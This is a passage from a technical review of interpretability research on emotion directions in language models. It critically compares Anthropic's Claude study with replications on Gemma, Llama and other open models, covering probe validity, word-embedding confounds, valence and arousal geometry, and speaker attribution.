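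A probe can fail this second check. Sofroniew and colleagues also trained a classifier on dialogues to detect emotions that a character feels but may not express. It did well on held-out dialogues of the same kind, but its top passages in natural documents had little discernible emotional content, and they concluded that it had probably overfitted. For the main emotion vectors, they published selected passages rather than an error rate, and a selection can leave out passages that don't fit the emotion. When Hollowell repeated the check on Gemma, most of the top passages for "desperate" and "surprised" had no relevant emotional content, and both sets included a patent for a combustion engine. For 90 of the 171 vectors, the most active token was a number, a punctuation mark, a blank or a function word such as "the". Hollowell still found that the vectors mostly respond to emotional stretches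 of text, even where the most active token is uninformative.

Another check is to multiply a vector by the matrix that turns the final activation into next-token scores. This technique, called the *logit lens*, shows which tokens the vector directly makes more likely. The "desperate" vector raises the scores of "desperate", "urgent" and "bankrupt", and the "sad" vector raises those of "grief", "tears" and "lonely". The prompt kept the word "desperate" out of the stories, so the "desperate" vector cannot simply record how often that word occurred in them.

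The eviction message comes from the next test, a set of 12 user messages, each written to evoke one emotion without naming it. In others, a user's dog has died that morning after fourteen years (sad), a coworker has won a promotion with the user's work (angry), or someone is breaking into the user's flat while their phone runs out of battery (afraid). Sofroniew and colleagues measured the cosine similarity between each vector and the activation at the Assistant colon. This is the projection score divided by the length of the activation, which keeps large activations from automatically producing large scores. The high values occurred where each message was paired with its intended emotion. The "loving" vector was also active for all 12 messages, perhaps because the model was about to write something caring.

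Hollowell tried the same 12 messages on Gemma. Under the strict scoring rule, which requires the right emotion to score highest, the vectors failed on all 12. Some vectors scored high on every message. The invented example has the same problem if the new activation is not centred: the happy score rises from −0.50 to 1.50, almost level with afraid, because an average story already scores 2 on the happy vector. When Hollowell subtracted each vector's average over the 12 messages, the right emotion ranked in the top 15 of 171 every time. Hollowell does not count this as a success, because the correction was added after the failure. The test was also harder than the original in one respect, because Hollowell measured at the last token of the user's message instead of the Assistant colon. The test does show that the diagonal may depend on scoring choices that are easy to overlook.

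### Could the words alone explain it?

Even a perfect diagonal would not rule out that the vectors respond to associated words rather than emotion, because a message can avoid an emotion word and still be full of words that usually appear with it, as the eviction message is. The "loving" message, about a 30-year marriage, says that the user feels "grateful", which is one of the 171 emotion words.

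Barenholtz measured how well a classifier can perform using such companion words. A *static word embedding* gives each word one fixed vector, learned from which other words tend to occur near it, so "sharp" has the same vector in "a sharp pain" and "a sharp suit". Barenholtz took the 709 stories about 12 emotions that remained in the Qwen corpus and represented each by the average of its word vectors, which ignores word order and involves no language model. Barenholtz then followed Anthropic's method, including subtracting means and removing neutral components.

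On stories about new topics, these directions had an average AUC of 0.84 to 0.88, depending on the embedding. The AUC is the probability that a story about the emotion scores higher than a story about another emotion, so 0.5 is chance. Using them to classify stories gave the right emotion out of 12 for 41 to 51 percent of the stories, against 8.3 percent by chance. Directions made only from the emotion labels, without any stories, still reached an AUC of 0.75 to 0.80. In human-written online comments labelled with 27 emotions, removing every comment that contained an emotion word or a synonym lowered the AUC by only about 0.01, from 0.79–0.82 to 0.78–0.81.

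Wording could therefore still explain the results, even with the emotion word banned and success on new topics. Hollowell found something similar in Gemma. In vectors built only from the model's input embeddings, before any layer had run, "afraid" and "scared" already had a cosine similarity of 0.960, compared with 0.987 at layer 31. None of this proves that Claude relies on vocabulary alone, because Barenholtz did not have Claude's stories or activations, and a model that understands a situation would pass the same tests. But the 12 messages can't be used to determine which explanation is correct.

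### Same words, different meaning

The painkiller sentence is a better test. It is one of several templates with a number in them and reads "I just took {X} mg of tylenol for my back pain". Sofroniew and colleagues varied X between safe and dangerous values, and the activation of the emotion vectors at the Assistant colon changed with the dose. The researchers then followed this effect, and two others, through the model's layers.

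The more detailed dose test varies whether the user has just taken 1,000 or 8,000 mg of Tylenol. In both versions, the user feels great, reports that the pain is gone and asks for help getting more. The negation test compares a user who is feeling an emotion now with one who is not feeling it. In the anniversary test, a user who has been married for ten years writes that things have been "really hard" or "really good" lately. In both versions, the user also says that the couple are throwing a big party tomorrow, with close friends and live music, and asks what to do.

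| What changes | Early layers | Late layers | At the Assistant colon |
|---|---|---|---|
| "hard" or "good" before an identical ending | Large difference at the changed word, very little in the shared ending | The difference in "happy" continues into the ending, peaks at "throwing" and persists at a low level | "Happy" is much higher after "good" |
| 1,000 or 8,000 mg | No clear difference at the digit | "Terrified" is higher for 8,000 mg | The difference in "terrified" peaks here, in late layers |
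| "feeling X" or "not feeling X" | Both versions raise the vector at the emotion word, but they already differ by the end of the sentence | The negated version falls to near zero, the other stays high | The difference appears only in late layers |

In the anniversary test, the words about the party are identical in both messages, so any difference in their activations must have come from "hard" or "good" through attention. Early layers register the tone of the changed word but transfer little of it to the words that follow. Late layers transfer more, so "throwing" has a different emotional context in each message. This is evidence that the vectors respond to context, but of these results it is the weakest evidence that they capture meaning. "Hard" is already a negative word, and a model could carry its tone forward without representing what a party means for a couple in difficulty.

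The dose test is more demanding because neither "1" nor "8" has much emotional tone. A dose of 8,000 mg is alarming because the drug is toxic in large amounts, and the model has to combine several tokens to represent that danger. The rest of the message is cheerful, so a reading based on individual words would be cheerful too. But a vector that responded to large numbers of any kind would also rise, and ruling this out requires templates in which a larger number is harmless or good news. Sofroniew and colleagues conclude from their whole set of templates that neither wording nor numerical patterns explain the results. The user in this test is delighted, so the rise in "terrified" does not reflect the user's feelings.

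Negation is another problem for an account based on word averages. Adding the vector for "not" shifts the average in the same direction whether the sentence is about calm or anger, so it cannot selectively cancel the named emotion. In Claude's late layers, the named emotion falls to around zero rather than turning into its opposite, which is reasonable because someone who is not angry need not be calm. The negation result also complicates any sharp division between early and late layers. By the word "now", at the end of the user's statement, even early layers distinguish the negated version from the unnegated one, so some combining of words happens early. At the Assistant colon, which has no emotional content of its own, the distinction appears only in later layers.

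Sofroniew and colleagues conclude that early layers mostly encode the emotional connotations of words regardless of context, while later layers use the context to represent the emotion relevant to the text the model is about to produce. This is why they work two-thirds of the way through the model. Early layers show no effect of the dose, but their vectors do distinguish "hard" from "good", which suggests that the missing effect isn't simply due to poor vectors. Barenholtz accepts that averaged word vectors cannot be used to test the graded scenarios, and considers those scenarios and steering the most likely sources of evidence about the model itself.

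### What limits these results

The researchers extracted the emotion vectors from stories that Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote itself, so the "nervous" vector represents nervousness as Claude portrays it. Those portrayals are conventional. In two of the five published "nervous" stories someone wipes their palms on their jeans, as does the "desperate" man in the pawn shop, and in two of the five "surprised" stories someone's jaw goes slack. Subtracting the overall mean does not remove such phrases, because they are concentrated in a few emotions, and neither does projecting out the neutral dialogues, which don't contain them. Sofroniew and colleagues acknowledge that the vectors probably still contain some confounds from the dataset, and Hollowell repeats their caution that probes built from stories may favour stereotypical or explicit expressions of emotion.

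The effect was visible in Hollowell's Gemma vectors. The top 20 passages for each of 16 fear-related emotions could have given up to 320 different peaks but gave only 72, and Hollowell describes the whole group as acting like a single detector for racing hearts. Someone who writes about a death in flat, practical sentences gives none of these cues.

Some evidence suggests that the format of the stories matters less. Sofroniew and colleagues made a second set of vectors from emotional dialogues between a person and an AI. On the messages with implicit emotion, the two sets gave similar readings, with an average squared correlation of 0.66. But a model wrote both sets of texts, so the agreement isn't evidence about emotion in human writing. A fuller test would vary the writer. *Where Do Models Find Happiness?* (2026) partly does this by having two small open models each read stories written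 by both models.

Nobody outside Anthropic can rerun the original experiments, because the company does not release the weights of Claude Sonnet 4.5. It published the emotion words, the topics, the prompts and some sample stories, but no code, no full set of stories and no neutral dialogues. It reported several results only as charts, without the underlying numbers. Hollowell could rebuild much of the procedure on Gemma, an open model, but had to decide details such as how to apply the neutral correction across layers. The dose, negation and anniversary comparisons remain untested on Gemma because they require the length of the activation at each token, which Hollowell did not save. The experiments that best separate meaning from wording therefore depend most heavily on Anthropic's account of its own model.

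## Whether other models represent emotions in the same way

Researchers can compare how emotion vectors are arranged in different models by looking at which emotions lie close together and along which axes they differ most. They cannot compare Claude's "afraid" vector directly with another model's, because the individual numbers in an activation mean different things in different networks.

The arrangement of emotion vectors in Claude Sonnet 4.5 resembles psychologists' maps of human emotions. Sofroniew and colleagues computed the cosine similarity between every pair of their 171 vectors, which is 1 when two vectors point the same way, 0 when they are perpendicular and −1 when they are opposite. Fear and anxiety have a high similarity, while joy and sadness have a negative one. A clustering algorithm set to form ten groups put joy with excitement and elation, sadness with grief and melancholy,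 and anger with hostility and frustration.

The researchers then applied principal component analysis to the 171 vectors to find the axes along which they vary most. For 45 emotions that human volunteers had rated in an earlier study, positions on the first axis correlated with ratings of valence (pleasantness) at r = 0.81, and positions on the second with ratings of arousal at r = 0.66, where 1 would be a perfect linear match. The two axes together account for only about 41 percent of the variation among the vectors, so valence and arousal leave out most of the differences among them.

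Sofroniew and colleagues call this result an unsurprising sanity check. They expect that a simple embedding model, applied to the stories or even to the emotion words alone, might show similar structure. The history Hollowell recounts supports this expectation. In the 1950s, Osgood and colleagues found that something close to valence and arousal dominated people's judgements of what words mean. In 2016, Hollis and Westbury found valence, but not arousal, among the leading components of static word embeddings. Tigges and colleagues (2023) showed that transformers represent positive and negative sentiment along a direction that also affects their output, and that part of this information collects at punctuation marks and names. Finding a valence axis in another model is therefore good evidence that the extraction worked, but weak evidence that the model has learned anything beyond which words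 go together.

### Two small models and two sets of stories

In *Where Do Models Find Happiness?*, researchers at ETH Zurich tested whether the arrangement depends on the model or on the stories. They used two open models, Apertus-8B (32 layers) and Gemma-4-E4B (42 layers). Each model wrote nine stories for each of the 171 emotions, then processed both sets of 1,539 stories. The researchers removed directions found in 40 neutral texts, repeated the principal component analysis at almost every layer, and compared the axes with a large dictionary of human ratings for English words. The ratings used for Claude came from a different source, so the correlations are only roughly comparable.

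| Correlation with human ratings | Stories by Apertus | Stories by Gemma |
|---|---|---|
| Apertus-8B, valence, best layer | 0.72 (layer 23) | 0.76 (layer 31) |
| Apertus-8B, valence, two-thirds of the way up (layer 21) | 0.69 | 0.57 |
| Gemma-4-E4B, valence, best layer | 0.79 (layer 13) | 0.83 (layer 16) |
| Gemma-4-E4B, valence, two-thirds of the way up (layer 28) | 0.02 | 0.10 |
| Apertus-8B, arousal, best layer | 0.21 (layer 1) | 0.45 (layer 26) |
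| Gemma-4-E4B, arousal, best layer | 0.20 (layer 40) | 0.43 (layer 36) |

Apertus and Gemma-4-E4B both come close to Claude on valence at their best layers, but those layers are at different depths. In Apertus, the valence correlation stays at about 0.1 or below from layer 2 to layer 17, then rises steeply. In Gemma-4-E4B, it is high in the early layers, and on Gemma's stories it drops from 0.83 at layer 16 to 0.14 at layer 17. A researcher who used a layer two-thirds of the way through, as Anthropic did, would find a clear valence axis in Apertus but miss the one in Gemma-4-E4B.

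Gemma-4-E4B may still represent valence despite the drop. If some other difference between the vectors grows larger, it becomes the first component, and valence moves to a lower one. The researchers also compared the whole arrangement of vectors between layers, on a scale where 1 means identical, and every pair of layers in Gemma-4-E4B scored at least 0.73. They infer that the valence information survives the drop. A probe trained on the valence ratings at each layer would test this more directly.

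The valence axis also changes direction between layers. In Gemma-4-E4B, the axes of neighbouring layers had cosine similarities of at most about 0.55 in either direction. A direction found at one layer may therefore fail at another, even if both layers represent valence well. The researchers did no steering and leave open whether steering vectors would transfer.

How strongly arousal shows up depends heavily on which model wrote the stories. In both models, it is barely visible on Apertus's stories and about twice as strong on Gemma's. (The main text gives a slightly lower peak, 0.41, for the bottom right cell.) Apertus also does better on Gemma's stories than on its own, so the difference can't be due to each model processing its own writing best. The researchers suspect that Gemma's stories vary more in intensity and contain more bodily signs of it, but they did not analyse the texts.

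The small number of stories may also matter. Each emotion has only nine stories, but the collection has 100 topics, so no emotion can cover them all and differences in topic do not cancel out as they do in Anthropic's design. This noise might hide a weak arousal signal.

### A full-scale test in a base model

Hollowell's replication on Gemma 2 27B avoids this problem because it keeps the number and design of the original stories. At layer 31 of 46, the first component correlates with human valence ratings at 0.72 and the second with arousal ratings at 0.67, across the same 45 emotions used for Claude. The first component carries 26.7 percent of the variation, almost exactly the same share as in Claude. With only 45 emotions, the 95 percent intervals are wide (0.54 to 0.85 for valence and 0.48 to 0.80 for arousal), and both include the correlations found in Claude.

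Gemma 2 27B is a base model, so the result fits the claim that emotion directions come from pretraining. However, a comparison between two companies' models cannot show which differences are due to post-training.

The figure for arousal is almost identical to Claude's, but Hollowell does not call the result replicated because it depends on the layer and on the list of emotions. Below layer 27, the correlation between the second component and arousal changes sign repeatedly (it is +0.47 at layer 17 and −0.41 at layer 26), then settles at a high positive value. When Hollowell repeated the analysis with random subsets of 27 emotions, arousal moved off the second component in two out of three subsets, and the median correlation fell to 0.43.

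This seems to resolve a disagreement with Sun and colleagues (2026). Hollowell reports that they used 27 emotions and found a valence component in three instruction-tuned models, with correlations of up to 0.89, but no single component that matched arousal better than 0.54. When they fitted a combination of components to the human ratings, they recovered arousal at 0.87, and the same approach in Gemma 2 27B reached 0.89. These high values are weaker evidence than they look, because a fitted combination has more freedom to match the ratings than one fixed axis does. They do suggest that arousal can be decoded from the vectors, but its place as the second largest difference between emotions does not replicate reliably.

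Hollowell built vectors from Gemma's input embeddings, in effect running the test that Sofroniew and colleagues had only imagined. In these vectors, valence already correlated at 0.48 but arousal at only 0.18, and the overall arrangement had a similarity of 0.88 to that at layer 31. The sanity-check reading is therefore largely right for valence and for which emotions are neighbours, at least in this model, but the layers have to compute most of the arousal axis.

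Much of the change happens between layers 22 and 26, where the arrangement shifts towards its final form and the vectors begin to promote recognizable words. To measure how well the vectors promote such words, Hollowell ranked all 256,000 tokens by how strongly each emotion vector promotes them and checked where the emotion's own name ranked. The name's median rank improved from about 23,700 at layer 22 to 5,400 at layer 23.

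The clusters replicate less closely than the valence axis. On a scale where 1 means identical groupings and 0 means chance agreement, Gemma's ten clusters score 0.55 against Claude's. But the clustering algorithm starts from a random guess, and Gemma's own clusters agree with one another at only 0.69 on average when that guess changes. Exuberant joy, hostile anger and fear form similar clusters in both models. "Infatuated" and "bored" move between groups, and Claude's single cluster of fear and overwhelm is split in Gemma between fear and astonishment. So the broad families are reasonably reliable, but the number of clusters and their exact boundaries are not.

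### Smaller models and a problem of baselines

Jeong (2026), in *Extracting and Steering Emotion Representations in Small Language Models*, tested models as small as GPT-2, which has 124 million parameters. Jeong computed vectors for 20 emotions and measured how similar they were to each other. Opposite emotions had a positive similarity in every model. The lowest was 0.18, between "loving" and "hostile" in Mistral 7B, and the similarity between "happy" and "sad" never fell below 0.32. Jeong concludes that Anthropic's method does not transfer directly to small models and that their emotion structure differs qualitatively from that of frontier models.

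A difference in the arithmetic could produce the same result. Sofroniew and colleagues subtract the mean across all emotions. In Jeong's formula, the thing subtracted is the mean over neutral text, so every vector keeps whatever emotional texts have in common. Call this shared part $c$ and the part specific to an emotion $d_e$, so that

$$v_e = c + d_e.$$

Suppose that happy and sad are exact opposites, with $d_{\text{happy}} = (0, 1)$ and $d_{\text{sad}} = (0, -1)$, and that the shared part is $c = (2, 0)$. The vectors are then $(2, 1)$ and $(2, -1)$, and their cosine similarity is

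$$\frac{2 \times 2 + 1 \times (-1)}{\sqrt{5} \times \sqrt{5}} = \frac{3}{5} = 0.6.$$

Two perfectly opposed emotions, whose similarity would be −1 without $c$, come out as fairly similar. Jeong discusses the related problem that activations in many models cluster in a narrow cone whatever the text is about. In Gemma-3 1B, unrelated factual sentences had an average similarity of 0.988. Jeong therefore acknowledges that the positive similarities may hide a weak valence structure. Subtracting the mean across emotions would be an easy way to check.

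Hong (2026), in *Reproduction Report (Part 1)*, applied Anthropic's procedure to one of Jeong's models, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, using the full 205,200 stories and subtracting the mean across emotions. For all five pairs of opposites that Hong tried, including happy and sad, the two vectors pushed the model's next-token scores in opposing directions. The comparison with Jeong's work is imperfect because Hong measured the effect on output scores rather than the angle between the vectors, but the result makes it unlikely that this model really lacks a representation of valence.

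Hong did not examine the valence and arousal axes, but did repeat several of the checks from the previous section. Hong scored all 12 vectors on each of the 12 messages that imply an emotion without naming it, and the intended vector scored highest nine times. In the templates where only a number changes, such as the dose of a painkiller, 19 of 24 trends went in the expected direction. These results are evidence from outside Anthropic that the vectors respond to meaning rather than just wording. However, Hong describes the scores in the number test as cosine similarities but reports values up to 2.0. A cosine cannot exceed 1, so the scores must have been rescaled in a way Hong does not disclose. Hollowell's results on the same 12 messages show how much scoring choices can matter.

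Jeong and Hong also steered their models. Jeong's vectors changed the emotional tone of the text in nine models of up to 3 billion parameters, and an independent emotion classifier detected the expected change in 37 of 40 cases. In GPT-2, steering an aggressive passage towards "calm" cut the classifier's probability of anger from 0.945 at a strength of 0.01 to 0.041 at a strength of 0.02.

Hong instead tested whether steering changes which activities a model says it prefers. In Claude, steering with an emotion vector raised the steered activities further in the ranking when that vector correlated more strongly with the model's preferences (r = 0.85). In Llama, the relationship was stronger but negative (r = −0.96), and the shifts were only a few points, compared with hundreds in Claude. Hong attributes the reversal to Llama suppressing unsafe activities when steered toward positive emotions.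 Whatever the cause, two models with similar emotion vectors can respond very differently to steering with them.

Jeong reports that emotions separate best in the middle of the network and suggests that this holds for any architecture. The layer-by-layer evidence comes from one model, SmolLM2, at four depths, so it does not justify a general rule. The average similarity between SmolLM2's emotion vectors was 0.96 a quarter of the way up, 0.36 halfway, 0.41 at three quarters and 0.93 at the end. These results do not contradict those for Gemma-4-E4B, because similarity between vectors and agreement with human ratings are different measures.

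### Human writing and other languages

All these vectors come from texts that models wrote or, for Jeong's reading condition, from a handful of prepared passages. Reichman, Avsian and Heck (2025), in *Emotions Where Art Thou*, used machine-written text only to find the directions. They took neutral sentences rewritten to express different emotions, found the main axes of variation in the activations, and tested those axes on eight collections of human writing. The collections cover six languages and include English news headlines, Reddit comments, German plays from the 18th and 19th centuries, Hindi short stories and French texts for children.

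For each emotion, the researchers compared the average activation on the human texts with the average on the synthetic ones. Across versions of Llama 3.1, OLMo 2 and Ministral, the mean cosine similarity was between 0.83 and 0.94, with little difference between English and the other languages. In Llama it rose from 0.84 in the base model to 0.93 or 0.94 in the instruction-tuned one. These figures compare each emotion only with its own counterpart. A value of 0.9 would mean little if "anger" in the Hindi stories were almost as similar to synthetic "joy" as to synthetic "anger".

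In a stricter test, linear probes trained on the synthetic axes identified the emotion in human texts correctly 39 to 47 percent of the time. The collections use different sets of labels, so there is no single chance level for comparison, but this is far below the near-perfect scores that probes reach on text like their training data. The emotion directions carry over to human writing and to other languages, but with substantial loss.

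*Latent Structure of Affective Representations in Large Language Models* used only human-written text, asking Gemma-2-9B and Mistral-7B to label the emotion in Reddit comments from GoEmotions. The study then trained a classifier for each pair of emotions and treated its accuracy as the distance between them, since emotions that are easy to tell apart must lie far apart. It used these distances to draw a two-dimensional map of the emotions at every layer. The maps matched human ratings of valence and arousal better than chance in 36 of Gemma's 42 layers and 17 of Mistral's 32, including Mistral's last 14.

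Two features of the design weaken this finding somewhat. The maps use only the comments that the models labelled correctly, about 19 and 14 percent of the total, so they describe the cases that were easy for the models to classify. The test also scores the map as a whole, so a good fit on valence can make up for a poor one on arousal.

The maps resemble a V, with neutral at the point and pleasant and unpleasant emotions along the two arms, because strongly pleasant and strongly unpleasant emotions both tend to be intense. Arousal then depends largely on how far an emotion is from neutral in either direction. Whether it forms its own axis depends on how many emotions on the list are calm but pleasant or calm but miserable. This may partly explain why arousal appears as an axis for some sets of emotions and not others, although Hollowell found only a weak V (r = 0.24) among the 171 vectors.

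### From directions to neurons and attention heads

In *Do LLMs "Feel"?*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) looked for the parts of Llama 3.2 3B, a 28-layer model, that produce its emotion directions. With help from GPT-4o-mini, they wrote 480 short descriptions of everyday events without emotion words, and instructed the model to respond to each one with anger, sadness, happiness, fear, surprise and disgust in turn. Because the event is the same in all six versions, subtracting their average activation from each one leaves mainly the emotion. The resulting directions represent the emotion the model is about to express, which may differ from the one it detects in a user. The activations began to cluster by emotion at layer 9.

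Each neuron in a feed-forward block adds a fixed vector $w_j$ to the residual stream, multiplied by the neuron's current activity $g_j$. Its contribution to an emotion direction $v_e$ is therefore

$$c_j = g_j\,(w_j^\top v_e).$$

Wang and colleagues ranked the neurons by this number. No such simple calculation works for attention heads, which each move one kind of information between tokens, so the researchers switched them off one at a time and measured how much the activation along the emotion direction fell.

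Switching off the top two to four neurons in each layer caused most of the decline in the emotion score on new events, and switching off up to 128 added little. The attention heads followed the same pattern. Some decline was inevitable because the researchers chose neurons that push along the direction that defines the score, but it is surprising that so few neurons caused most of it. The score measures a position in activation space, so this experiment alone does not show that the replies became less emotional.

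The researchers then linked the most influential neurons and heads across layers into what they call emotion *circuits*. When they amplified these circuits instead of prompting the model, 99.65 percent of the replies expressed the intended emotion, according to GPT-4o-mini's labels, which they checked by hand. The figure was 91.22 percent for ordinary steering and 98.96 percent for prompting. Since the circuits controlled emotion clearly better than steering but only slightly better than prompting, they are more valuable as evidence that specific components can drive emotional expression.

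Reichman and colleagues conclude that emotional content is spread widely over neurons and layers. This is compatible with Wang and colleagues' apparently opposite finding, because Reichman and colleagues counted neurons that detect an emotion, while Wang and colleagues ranked neurons by how much they contribute to expressing it. Many neurons could respond to fear in a text while only a few contribute to a fearful reply.

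Earlier work on emotion recognition also gave a diffuse picture. Hollowell reports that Tak and colleagues (2025) found that open models infer emotions mainly in their middle layers. Wang and colleagues point out that the interventions in that study had unstable effects from layer to layer, and that in another study, switching off supposed "emotion neurons" had inconsistent or trivial effects. The sparse-autoencoder features described in the first section, which also concern recognition, appear in middle and later layers.

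### What carries over from model to model

A valence axis is the most reliable finding, followed by broad emotion families such as joy, anger and fear. These appear in a base model and in models from several companies, so they are very unlikely to be peculiar to how Anthropic trained Claude. Word embeddings already contain most of this structure, so finding it in many models is little evidence of how well any of them understands a person's situation.

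Arousal would be better evidence, since Gemma 2 27B has to compute it, but its strength varies with the stories, the list of emotions and the layer. The best layer differs so much between models that researchers need to find it separately for each one, using texts they did not use to build the vectors. The weakness on arousal matters for anyone designing a monitor for distressed users, because a user in a panic and a user numb with grief both have very negative valence and differ mostly in arousal.

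## Whose emotion the model represents

A monitor can detect panic without identifying who is panicking. When a "sad" vector becomes more active on a message about a dead dog, it may reflect the user's grief, the gentle tone of the reply the model is preparing, or just the topic, since most texts about dead pets are sad. These usually occur together, because a sad person tends to write about a sad event and get a gentle answer. To separate them, researchers need cases where the user's emotion, the tone of the reply and the topic don't match.

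### The user's message and the planned reply

Sofroniew and colleagues wrote eight prompts in which the Assistant should not simply share the user's mood. In one, the user has put all their retirement savings into a cryptocurrency that a coworker recommended. In another, a user who has had sharp chest pains for weeks is sure they are nothing to worry about. In a third, the user complains that Claude's last response was a waste of time. Every prompt ends with the question "What do you think?" They read the emotion vectors at the full stop before that question and again at the colon after "Assistant".

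The readings at the two places correlated only weakly (r = 0.11). The topic is the same at both, so a vector that tracked only the topic should have given similar readings. Some emotions, such as a user's excitement, carried over when the Assistant could reasonably share them. Others did not carry over, and the model seemed to prepare a calm reply when users criticized it or were afraid of AI.

The researchers then had Claude write the first 20 tokens of each reply and averaged the readings over those tokens. Readings at the colon predicted these averages with r = 0.87, compared with 0.59 for readings on the user's message. The colon therefore seems to hold something like a planned tone for the reply rather than an echo of the user's mood.

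The three correlations fit together awkwardly. If all of them came from the same data points, the first could not be lower than

$$0.59 \times 0.87 - \sqrt{(1-0.59^2)(1-0.87^2)} \approx 0.12,$$

so 0.11 is possible only because of rounding. It would be quite a coincidence for the data to sit exactly at this limit. More likely, the researchers computed the figures over different sets of emotions or slightly different tokens. The contrast between user and Assistant is probably real, but the exact value of 0.11 should not carry much weight.

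The correlation of 0.87 may also overstate how well activations at the colon predict the emotion in a particular reply. The "loving" vector rose at the colon in all eight scenarios, whatever the user expressed, which Sofroniew and colleagues interpret as the model preparing a caring response. If "loving" is high and "hostile" is low at every colon and in every reply, the correlation will be high even if activations at the colon don't predict how one reply differs from another. Subtracting each vector's average over the eight prompts, as Hollowell did with Gemma, would show how much of the prediction is specific to the message.

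A longer transcript shows the same split between speakers. A user writes with frantic excitement about talking to an AI, and the Assistant answers warmly. The "happy" vector is active on both turns, while "calm" is essentially inactive on the user's exclamations but active on the colon and the reply. The researchers chose this and several other examples from the transcripts with the highest readings, so it doesn't show how common the pattern is.

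### Recalling an emotion when a person comes up again

Attribution also matters within a single message, which may mention several people in different moods. Sofroniew and colleagues wrote 16 short texts in which two people feel different emotions, followed by a sentence that refers to both. When that sentence refers to a calm friend as "her", the "calm" vector is low in early layers and rises in later ones, while the vector for the other person's emotion stays low.

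The word "her" carries no emotion, so the later layers must have retrieved "calm" from earlier in the text and matched it to the right person. This is better evidence of attribution than the eight prompts, because the speaker and the topic stay the same and only the person under discussion changes. However, the texts name both emotions outright, so they test whether the model can keep track of who feels what, which is easier than inferring an unstated feeling. The next section covers the similar problem of keeping track of what each person believes.

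This suggests a test for the eviction message. If the user goes on to mention the landlord, "desperate" should be low at the word "landlord" and rise when the text returns to the user.

### Present-speaker and other-speaker directions

The vectors used so far come from stories, which usually follow one character. To separate the emotions of two speakers in a conversation, Sofroniew and colleagues had a model write dialogues of six to ten exchanges between a human and an AI. They assigned each speaker an emotion at random, so an excited human might talk to a melancholy assistant. The researchers instructed the model to make both emotions evident without naming them.

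The researchers could then sort the activations in two ways, by whose turn they came from and by whose emotion they were averaged over. This gives four sets of vectors:

| | Averaged by the human's emotion | Averaged by the Assistant's emotion |
|---|---|---|
| **Tokens in the human's turns** | Present speaker | Other speaker |
| **Tokens in the Assistant's turns** | Other speaker | Present speaker |

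A simplified model shows why the random assignment matters. Suppose an activation in the Assistant's turn is a sum

$$h = p(a) + o(u) + r,$$

where $p(a)$ depends on the Assistant's emotion $a$, $o(u)$ depends on the user's emotion $u$, and $r$ is everything else. Averaging over all dialogues with an afraid user keeps $o(\text{afraid})$ and blends the Assistant's emotions together. Subtracting the average over all user emotions then leaves

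$$v_{\text{other, afraid}} = o(\text{afraid}) - \bar{o}.$$

The Assistant's own emotion cancels only if it is unrelated to the user's. If the model that wrote the dialogues tended to make the Assistant calmer when the user was afraid, the vector would contain part of $p(\text{calm})$.

The two present-speaker sets were very similar to each other, as were the two other-speaker sets. Between the two groups, however, the vectors for the same emotion were nearly perpendicular, so "I am angry" and "the person I'm talking to is angry" lie along almost unrelated directions. The emotions are still arranged in much the same way within each group. The original story vectors are closer to the present-speaker set.

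The vectors changed little when the researchers replaced "Human" and "Assistant" with "Person 1" and "Person 2", or when the dialogue appeared as a story told by the Assistant. The directions thus seem to be tied to whoever is speaking, not to the user or Claude in particular. *Functional Emotion Without Character* (2026), a commentary on these findings, calls the representations "relationally indexed". Sofroniew and colleagues found no direction reserved for the Assistant's own emotions, but they do not rule one out. The discussion of steering experiments covers a separate claim that a "pain" direction responds to harm aimed at the model.

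The "desperate" level at the colon after the eviction message, the result that opened this report, may reflect the urgency of the coming reply more than the user's despair. It was measured with a story vector, and story vectors mostly follow the present speaker, who at the colon is the Assistant. In another transcript, a user asks whether it is safe to mix cocaine and alcohol. "Desperate" is barely active while the Assistant lists the medical risks but strongly active when it urges the user to call a helpline. The other-speaker vector would be a better measure of the user's desperation at the colon.

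The rise in "loving" at the colon might look different with vectors made from dialogues. On the 12 messages that imply an emotion, story vectors and present-speaker vectors agreed well for most emotions but much less for "loving" and "calm".

### A feeling or a reaction to it

Word choice alone might explain the near-orthogonal geometry. Angry people use angry words whether the transcript calls them "Human" or "Person 1", so a vocabulary detector would also produce similar present-speaker vectors. People often apologize to someone who is angry, so the other-speaker vector might only detect apologies. Barenholtz showed how well averaged word vectors work on emotional stories. Applying the same test to these dialogues would show how much of the two-by-two pattern comes from wording.

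Steering offers some evidence about what the other-speaker vectors contain. The researchers prompted the model with only "Hi, Claude." and added one vector at a time while it wrote up to 50 tokens. With the present-speaker "afraid" vector, the model wrote that it didn't know what to do and needed help, while with the other-speaker version it told the user that they were safe. The other-speaker "angry" vector produced an apology, and "nervous" produced reassurance.

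These replies suggest that the model can use the direction to respond to someone else's emotion, since nothing in the greeting called for comfort or an apology. But not all the published samples show this. Under the other-speaker "surprised" vector, the model welcomed the user to a luxury car dealership, and under "calm" it produced unrelated chatter.

The geometry also links the two sets of vectors. For six emotions with clear steering effects, Sofroniew and colleagues looked for the present-speaker vectors most similar to each other-speaker vector:

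| Other speaker's emotion | Most similar present-speaker emotions (cosine similarity) |
|---|---|
| Angry | sorry (0.355), guilty (0.338), docile (0.332) |
| Afraid | valiant (0.268), paranoid (0.251), vigilant (0.219) |
| Nervous | impatient (0.331), grumpy (0.315), irritated (0.301) |
| Loving | grief-stricken (0.297), heartbroken (0.261), overwhelmed (0.230) |
| Proud | amazed (0.293), surprised (0.293), thankful (0.271) |
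| Happy | astonished (0.304), disgusted (0.291), horrified (0.270) |

Contrition towards an angry person and courage towards a frightened one are sensible reactions. Irritation with a nervous person is plausible but unhelpful, because it could make them more nervous. Disgust and horror at someone's happiness are hard to explain as reactions. The similarities are also modest, so these matches leave most of each other-speaker vector unexplained.

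Across the whole set of emotions, high arousal in one speaker tended to go with lower arousal in the other (r = −0.47), while valence showed no meaningful relationship (r = 0.07). The arousal pattern could reflect a common habit in conversation, where one person stays calm when the other is agitated. It could also come from the leak described above, as Sofroniew and colleagues note. They add that because Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote the dialogues, even a bias in the data might show what reactions the model predicts.

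An other-speaker vector may be hard to use for detecting a user's distress because it may mix the user's emotion with the usual response to it. If it does, a model that detects the user's fear but is about to answer coldly might give a weaker reading than one about to offer comfort.

### The search for a lasting emotional state

The findings so far concern the emotion relevant at a particular point in the text. But a grieving person stays sad even while discussing a train timetable. Sofroniew and colleagues note that human emotions typically persist in this way, and looked for a direction in Claude that reflects a character's emotion at every token, even when the character is talking about something else.

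They generated conversations in five conditions. In each, an introduction describes what a character feels, and the researchers then trained one classifier on the activations from that character's turns. It had to choose among 15 emotions, so guessing would be right 6.7 percent of the time. These are the results on the tenth of the data that they held out:

| Condition | What the character does | Accuracy |
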